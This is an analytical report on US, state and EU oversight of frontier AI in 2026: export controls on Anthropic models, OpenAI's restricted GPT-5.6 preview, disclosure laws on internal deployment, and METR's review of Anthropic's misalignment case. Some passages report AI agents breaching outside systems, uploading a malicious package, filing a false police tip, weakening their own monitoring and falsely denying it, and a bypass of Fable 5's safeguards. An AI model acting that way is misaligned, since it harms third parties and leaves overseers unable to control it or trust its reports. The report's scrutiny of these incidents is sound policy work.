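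Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. It wrote that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, also found the flaws, and that every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the order took away a capability that an attacker could easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests in its own defense, and nobody can repeat them without the prompts in Amazon's report. The Commerce Department's quoted statements contain no technical account to compare with Anthropic's.

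The limits ended in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain partners to use Mythos 5. An annex to his letter listed the partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that they were more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies. Axios reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". News reports quoted the letter but did not reproduce the list.

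On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could restore the controls if Anthropic failed to do so. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

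The government continued to influence access to Mythos 5 after its legal order ended. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. Anthropic's October rules for the top access tier made a similar arrangement permanent.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Lutnick relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, and on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

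The regulation fits the order poorly. It concerns users linked to a short list of countries, such as Russia and China, while the letter covered nearly all foreigners, including a Canadian accountant asking Fable 5 about a spreadsheet.

A larger doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as sending it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable users see only the model's answers, not its weights or code. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology alone was not a release. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, adds that three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011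 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules.

The department could reply that a model's answers reveal its technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this practice, called distillation. But the rules on releases to foreigners expressly exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. On balance the legal basis looks weak, although Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the security concern some factual support.

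Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The department lifted the controls a week later, which gave the court less reason to rule on them. Unless a court does rule, the next developer to receive such a letter will not know whether it is lawful, and will probably comply as Anthropic did.

### About 20 customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's restriction was not based on a comparable legal document. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. Politico reported that OpenAI had not originally planned any limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. The limit also covered the two smaller models in the series, Terra and Luna.

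OpenAI described the partners as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it sent officials a list. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) cited Bloomberg's stronger claim that the government approved access customer by customer. OpenAI did not name the partners in its announcement or explain how they were chosen.

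The company accepted the limit as the quickest route to a wider release, but it objected. It did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI put the models on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release them, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions were entirely up to the companies.

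That is consistent with the June order as a statement of law, but it is less convincing as an account of what happened. Anthropic had reportedly declined a request to withdraw a model and then received an order backed by criminal penalties. When OpenAI received a request two weeks later, it had good reason to expect a similar order if it refused.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
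| Start of limit | 12 June | 12 June | 26 June |
| Legal basis | Export controls | Export controls | None cited; a request |
| Customers during the limit | None | None at first, then over 100 US institutions | About 20 partners |
| End of limit | Controls lifted 30 June, back online 1 July | Controls lifted 30 June, wider access still under discussion | 9 July |
| Stated reason | Risk of foreign military use, without details | The same | Not in OpenAI's announcement |

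The government published no criteria for restricting any of these models, choosing their users or lifting the limits.

### What CAISI does

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency within the Commerce Department. It has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under these agreements it tests models for national security risks before release, partly in classified environments, according to Machine Herald's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026).

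CAISI examines both what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. It began testing Anthropic's classifiers before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and continued afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. In June 2026, CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change that followed Amazon's report.

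Developers enter these agreements voluntarily, and CAISI cannot itself order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. But CAISI is part of the department that issued the June directive, so a developer deciding whether to cooperate with the testers has to consider the secretary's powers.

CAISI publishes some evaluations, such as a 2025 report on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download. Its verdict on Fable 5 came from Anthropic, which wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic did not report how many attacks the researchers had tried or how many had worked. Other researchers can do little with a one-line endorsement relayed by the company that benefits from it, whereas AISI's report on Mythos Preview included figures they could use.

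The June order does not mention CAISI. It gives the main work to the Treasury, the NSA and the agency that protects civilian networks, and requires them only to consult the Commerce Department. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored a rival bill, said oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

### The unpublished framework

The White House met its 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework but did not publish it. The order classifies the cyber benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August officials went through the draft with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

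The public knows about the rulebook mainly from people familiar with the meeting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit a version close to the one they will launch. That would avoid the confusion over checkpoints that affected AISI's first Mythos results, though it leaves less time to fix the problems testers find.

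During the review, the model would stay in a secure environment with detailed logs, and the developer's own employees would have limited access to it. If officials enforce this, it would restrict internal use as well as release, which few earlier proposals did.

Models with published weights appear to fall outside the framework. This helps companies that want to avoid a review, but some developers of such models fear that customers will prefer closed products that look government-approved. Firms that officials did not brief have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

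On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it, the Washington Examiner reported. The NSA's director was already responsible for deciding which models the framework covers. Intelligence officials, who work largely in secret, therefore hold two of the most important roles in American oversight of AI.

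### Should the government control the list?

The simplest argument for letting the government decide is that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's management. For Americans, at least, this addresses the complaint that a private company had ranked the country's infrastructure.

The government also has information that no developer has. Intelligence agencies may know which foreign intelligence services are seeking access and which seemingly respectable companies have ties to them. Semafor reported that American officials worried that some Mythos partners were too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. A developer that checks applicants by their security certificates could easily miss such a link. Outsiders can't judge whether the worry was justified, because any evidence is secret.

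The government can also set limits that apply to every developer. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos placed no limit on OpenAI, whereas the administration restricted both companies' models within two weeks. This power is in principle the best reason for public control, because one careful developer achieves little if its competitors release similar models. But the framework that followed is voluntary and apparently doesn't cover published weights. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that Anthropic said could reproduce Amazon's findings, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Lutnick cannot take it offline by sending a letter.

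Critics object first to the lack of a published test. One argument for keeping the benchmark secret is that a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, but this argument does not apply to the general rules. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish the technical features that concern it, using an existing export category for newly controlled items. Developers would then know in advance what might bring a restriction, and the evidence about particular enemies could stay classified.

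The June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and news reports on the 26 June letter mention no appeal procedure for an organisation missing from the annex. A hospital network left off the list could ask Anthropic, which had no power to add it, or the Commerce Department, which had not announced how it chose the organisations on it. Anthropic argued in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Applicants whom Anthropic turned down for Glasswing could have asked it to meet the same standards in its own decisions.

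There are reasons to suspect favouritism, but it is hard to prove. The Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over limits on military use of its models, and the June directive singled the company out over abilities that Anthropic said GPT-5.5 shared. But the administration soon restricted OpenAI too, and it lifted Anthropic's controls within three weeks. A lasting problem is that companies have an incentive to stay on good terms with officials. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility with the administration could get in the way. A company in that position may accept a bad decision without protest.

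US allies had the least say in who could use the models. The directive applied equally to British and Russian cyber defenders, and the partial restoration of access went to American institutions. Axios reported that losing the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities, and European officials complained of their new dependence on Washington.

Despite these objections, a government may need the power to stop a dangerous release when a developer misjudges its own model. Approving customers one at a time is harder to defend. Nobody explained why GPT-5.6 was safe with only about 20 customers on 26 June but with everyone on 9 July, or what the tests in between had changed.

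### Who had to answer to whom

Anthropic faced all three parts of accountability in June. It had to explain its safeguards, officials questioned it in daily talks, and it could not offer two products until the officials were satisfied. OpenAI went through a milder version without a formal order. For a few weeks, the government had more control over these companies' releases than any outside body had in the earlier cases.

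The officials themselves had to explain far less. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick 12 questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office. They asked what evaluations the directive was based on, whether other models had the same abilities, what would end the restriction and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process in the statute it cited. They requested a reply by 26 June. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic that day, as reported, answered almost none of these questions, and Axios wrote that it was unclear how the company had addressed the government's concerns. Congress can legislate and a court can strike down an order, but neither did so before the restrictions ended.

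Public knowledge grew much less than government oversight. People learned that Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, how Anthropic had responded, and roughly what it had promised in return. Nearly all of this came from the company's own posts or from letters that reporters obtained. The public did not see the framework, the threshold for covered models or the names on the approved lists. In July, a foreign Glasswing member still waiting for Mythos 5 could not tell from published information whether Anthropic or the US government was delaying its access.

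## Disclosure laws and models used only inside the company

Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by late February 2026, at least six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that the model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". They also cite the company's figure of an average fourfold gain in productivity among its staff.

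California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models all deal with a developer's internal use of its models. During those six weeks, only California's law gave an official a clear right to a document about risks from the model's internal use, and that document was a summary Anthropic would have written itself.

### What the rules required in those weeks

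California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first law of its kind in the United States. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, so it applied throughout the six weeks.

The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is mostly about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or evades control.

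A large developer such as Anthropic must publish and follow a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule."

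If Anthropic reported by calendar quarter, a summary covering the model's first five weeks of internal use would have been due around the end of March. On another schedule, the office might have received nothing until after the launch. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because the summaries are confidential and only staff with a specific need to know may read them. The act does not expressly authorize the office to demand the full assessment behind a summary.

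The word "any" is a further weakness, because a developer that made no assessment during a quarter has nothing to summarise. The obligation to make one comes mainly from the developer's own framework, which it wrote and can change as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026, when Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview internally, she signed amendments that make the act similar to California's law and delay its effective date to 1 January 2027.

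The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), is stricter in a few places. A developer must get the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services before departing from quarterly summaries. The act also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state until they file a statement, even if they never release anything (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and needn't mention any model unless the office asks.

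In Europe, the most detailed document about a model is due only when the developer places the model on the market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to give the AI Office a Model Report at that point. The report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to build, supervise or test other models. It must also contain the results of relevant tests, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. Developers may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. Before the report is due, the AI Office mainly has the developer's general framework.

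The code does provide one indirect view of unreleased models. A Model Report for a product already on sale must outline how the developer plans to improve that product over the next six months, including by using other AI models, and how more advanced models may differ from it. The AI Office could therefore have learned from a report on Claude Opus 4.6 that something like Mythos was coming. If the report left this out or was vague about it, the Commission could do little before its enforcement powers began in August.

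| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties apply since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties need annual revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
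| What triggers a public report | Making a new or substantially modified model available to a third party | The same | Publishing a summary is required only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What only officials see | Summaries of risk assessments about internal use; incident reports | The same | Full framework and Model Report; incident reports |
| How often officials hear about internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | In the Model Report on market entry, then at least every six months for the most capable models on sale, with some exceptions |
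| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None in the code; the AI Act's fines apply |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum for one violation is 1 per cent of the usage credits that Anthropic committed to Project Glasswing. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendments cut New York's penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million.

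SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not the model is for sale. A developer that publicly called its internal use safe while its own tests showed otherwise could be fined, but only if someone found out about the tests. The ban does not cover reasonable statements made in good faith.

### Does lending a model count as deployment?

Both state laws require a public report when a developer deploys a model. They define deployment as giving a third party access to use, change or copy the model, or to build it into other software. The definition doesn't mention the general public, and it excludes only access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model.

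AISI's pre-launch tests and XBOW's assessment fall within that exception. But Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the Glasswing partners to find flaws in their own software, which is third-party use on any ordinary reading. A limited release therefore seems to count as deployment, so the developer owes the public a report.

If the partners who had the model before 7 April were mainly doing defensive work from the start, SB 53 required the report when the first of them got access, well before the launch. Anthropic could reply that the early weeks were a trial to get the partners' feedback on the model. The act doesn't specify whether the developer's purpose or the partner's counts. The contracts might help settle this, but they are private.

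The report doesn't have to include much about the issues that a limited release raises. It covers the release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. They can put this in a system card. They don't have to name their partners or explain how they chose them.

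A new checkpoint needs its own report only if it is a "substantially modified version" of the model, and each developer explains in its framework how it decides that. The law therefore might not have cleared up the confusion over which version of Mythos AISI had tested.

Disclosure laws also give secretive companies an advantage by treating internal use differently from deployment. A developer must publish a report if it gives a single hospital access to its model for defensive work, but it only has to provide confidential summaries if it spends a year using the same model to build the next one.

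### Federal law has not displaced the state laws

SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict, and Congress has considered overriding the states at least twice in 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither draft had become law by early December, and the president's June order on voluntary reviews did not repeal any state statute.

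SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between the developer and a federal body. The National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview in April, so this exception could matter for a withheld model, but outsiders would need to see the contract to know whether it does.

### Models that reached outside systems during tests

A model that a developer keeps from the public can still gain access to computers outside the company. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that acts through software tools) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

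By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face prompted members of Congress from both parties to propose letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

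Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models between July and September. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The withheld model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

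It is doubtful that any of the three sets of rules would have brought the news to Australia sooner. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident, which means one of these:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
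- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The Medicare breach, as publicly described, fits none of these. New York copied the definition, so its shorter 72-hour deadline would not have helped.

The EU code has a broader category for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. Signatories must send an initial report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities within five days of learning that their model was involved. The code does not require them to inform governments outside the EU, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such tests.

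All these deadlines start only when the developer knows about an incident, or at least has good reason to suspect one, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Police criticised a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

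The last item in California's list leaves much to the developer's judgement. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). It is debatable whether this shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the company makes the first assessment. If the company decides it does not, the state may never receive a report that it could dispute.

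California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in mid-November. He accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). These are still allegations, but they concern what the company did during development and testing, which a public report at release would have covered only after the fact.

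### Gaps in the laws

Outsiders have reasons besides break-ins to care about internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often give their staff "helpful-only" models, which have no training to refuse harmful requests. Such a model may also have access to private code and be able to start training runs. Because companies use these models to develop future products, internal decisions affect what the public later receives and how soon, and outsiders who wait to test the finished product miss those decisions.

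Kwon and Casper compared the two state laws, the EU rules and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps, which they call scope ambiguity, static compliance and information asymmetry.

Both state laws require a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A company could regard a model that 200 engineers use every day as still experimental. Kwon and Casper treat this as a critical flaw. It seems somewhat less serious than that, because developers must send officials summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, however small the use.

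The federal proposal has a larger gap. It would ban developers from deploying a model that doesn't comply, but it defines deployment as letting the model out of the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect a company that used the model only internally.

Kwon and Casper argue that most models a company uses in its own operations would fall under the EU AI Act, because the company has to build them into a working system with tools and permissions. Under this reading, regulators would have more authority than the Act's exemption for purely internal processes suggests. But Kwon and Casper accept that the AI Office would mostly see only the general framework for a model used only internally.

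Under static compliance, a company's reports can fall behind changes in its model. Suppose that a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and gives it new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, although each change looked too small to report. An official reading the next quarterly summary is reading about a model that is still changing. Kwon and Casper describe the summaries as quarterly, but California's flexible schedule could make them less frequent. The EU code instead requires signatories to update a Model Report after a material change, which on paper handles gradual improvement better, but the developer still decides which changes are material.

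The third gap, information asymmetry, is the hardest to close. When a model is on sale, regulators can learn about it from users, researchers, journalists and competitors. When a model is used only internally, they have none of these sources. Regulators may have the power to ask for details, but they must first know that the model exists. Officials will learn from New York's register which companies to ask, but not which models those companies are running. Both states also rely on summaries that no independent body checks.

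Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies must submit trial protocols before they test a drug on people. The comparison shows that oversight before sale is normal for dangerous products. It is less helpful for deciding what an AI inspector would do, because there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, as there is for radiation.

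### What a developer could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose more specific questions for developers to answer, in four categories.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the internal model relates to those on sale; its scores on tests of AI research skills; the share of computing used to run internal models |
| Usage | The tasks it performs; how long it works without human direction; how much of its work on training people review |
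| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the model; whether staff have tried to defeat the monitoring; results on tests for misaligned behaviour |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are; what the company does when the model behaves worryingly |

Charnock and colleagues build on earlier proposals, including a 2025 report by Acharya and Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. By their summary, the report recommended regular reporting on internal models, and either third-party evaluations or an oversight body. It also warned that a compromised internal model could manipulate safety research or insert flaws into code.

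One argument against disclosure is that it would help rivals. If a company moved much of its computing power to internal models, competitors might guess that it had made a breakthrough and speed up their own work. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only general or normalised figures for computing power. If even a summary would reveal too much or speed up the race, the company would instead share the information with outsiders under a non-disclosure agreement or with regulators in a confidential report. The objection is reasonable for computing budgets but weaker for many other items. For example, the percentage of code changes that a human reviewed would teach a competitor very little about how to build a better model.

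A detailed description of a monitoring system could also help attackers evade it, and Charnock and colleagues include misaligned models among those who might use the information. They propose that companies publish only general descriptions and send the details to trusted outsiders through secure channels. For example, a company could tell the public that it tested its monitors against deliberate evasion and report how often they failed, without revealing which methods worked.

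Disclosure can also help someone who wants to steal a model's weights, because it can reveal that the model exists, where it runs and who can reach it. Publishing names or locations would be reckless, but the approximate number of people with access is of little use to a thief. A developer has a stronger reason to keep a valuable model's existence secret, at least for a short time. Anthropic nevertheless announced Mythos Preview's abilities publicly while keeping the weights to itself, so it must have considered that risk manageable.

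Companies whose models do important work with little human supervision may also want to keep that from regulators and the public, which is a less respectable reason to stay quiet. Charnock and colleagues concede that no form of summary can fully remove this risk to a company's reputation. For the public, the lack of supervision is a reason to favour disclosure.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report test scores every 90 days or after each major update, whichever comes first. This seems manageable, since developers already run many of the same tests before releasing a model. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the most capable models are nearing the top scores on some of the tests, which will make the results less informative.

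### What a citizen can obtain

Anthropic's published framework had to explain in general how the company would manage a powerful unreleased model that it was using. But in March 2026, SB 53 gave Californians no right to learn that one such model, Mythos Preview, existed, unless early partners' access to it already counted as deployment.

Once a developer deploys a model, the public can read its transparency report. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must normally describe what kind of material it removed and why. The act exempts internal-use summaries and incident reports from public-records requests because the legislature reasoned that releasing the information could threaten public safety. That is a good reason to withhold a description of a weakness the company hasn't yet fixed, but a poor reason to withhold basic facts such as which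 companies submitted a summary and when.

She can report a critical safety incident herself, but the Office of Emergency Services is required to review only the developers' reports and may ignore hers. She also cannot sue a developer for penalties under the act, since only the attorney general can do that. From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual report on incidents for the legislature and the governor, with the details combined and the names removed. If a year has only one or two incidents, the report may contain little information.

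Her elected representatives may not see much more than she does. SB 53 expressly allows officials to send incident reports to the legislature, but that provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. New York's act lets its office share both the reports and the summaries with other government bodies.

New York will also publish a list of registered large developers and, from 2028, an annual report. The state's office can require companies to publish more through new regulations, without another law. A separate bill, published by the New York State Senate, covers outside verifiers that developers would hire to check whether the developers follow their own frameworks.

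In Europe, the public can read a shortened framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the developer may remove commercially sensitive material. In practice, a company that considers its internal use safe can decide that the public doesn't need a summary.

The federal reviews are even less transparent. A non-profit ethics watchdog has sued the Trump administration for failing to hand over information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

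## METR's reviews of Anthropic: an outside reader with privileged access

California's officials receive only a summary of what Anthropic concludes about the risks of its internal models. In 2026 the company chose to show far more to METR, a non-profit evaluator, which published three documents about Anthropic that autumn. The first, published on 20 October, reviewed the company's case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer never intended. The other two, published on 5 November, were METR's own estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and a review of what Anthropic had told the public about that speed-up.

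Both reviews concern Anthropic's *Risk Report*, which the company published in August 2026. It covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall. Model 2 was unreleased, so outsiders depended heavily on Anthropic's account of it. Anthropic removed some material from the public version but gave METR the internal version.

### Low risk, inadequate evidence

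Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. In February it had said very low, and it thought the evidence could still support that rating. Its argument rests on eight claims. According to three of them, its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from narrower kinds of misalignment. (Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the argument, which is hardly an outside opinion.)

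Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the report's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

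These judgements are compatible. Suppose a shop hires a cashier without checking any references. If the cashier can only open a till with $200 in it, the owner can reasonably expect no serious loss without knowing whether the cashier is honest. The owner has much less reason to expect that once the cashier has the key to the safe.

METR's agreement therefore goes out of date quickly. It applied to models from July, and METR had already tested a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5, by the time the review came out. The reasoning also depends on knowing what the models can do, and Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that the models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

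The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and they made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR already knew something about the monitoring because, according to its *Updates*, one of its staff had spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system and had found several new weaknesses. Someone who read only the public report would have been too optimistic about an important safeguard and could not have discovered the mistake.

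### How METR estimated a doubling in speed

In the acceleration assessment, METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI doing part of the research. The assessment did not start from a claim by Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews with employees. They saw benchmark scores, headcount, and figures on computing power and the use of AI. They also saw the company's forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

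The part of the estimate that outsiders can follow uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. It works like this:

1. METR measured how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025.
2. It measured how fast they had risen since then.
3. It divided the later rate by the earlier one and got 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
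4. It repeated the calculation with other reasonable choices of method, which gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

If the index had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, it would now be rising by 19. METR weighed this result together with evidence it could not publish and concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where success is fairly easy to define. It is less informative about work such as choosing which research question to pursue.

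The weakest point is a comparison with the rest of the industry. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the lower ratio may be the misleading one. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

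Outsiders could not see part of the acceleration because Anthropic had not released the models that showed it. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, though both figures carry wide uncertainty.

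METR attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, to AI. It called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. On a simple reading, if the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. To check this, a reader would need Anthropic's internal figures to separate AI's contribution from the effects of more staff and more computing power.

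Readers have even less information about the future. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Another expert with the same data might therefore have reached a different conclusion.

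### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

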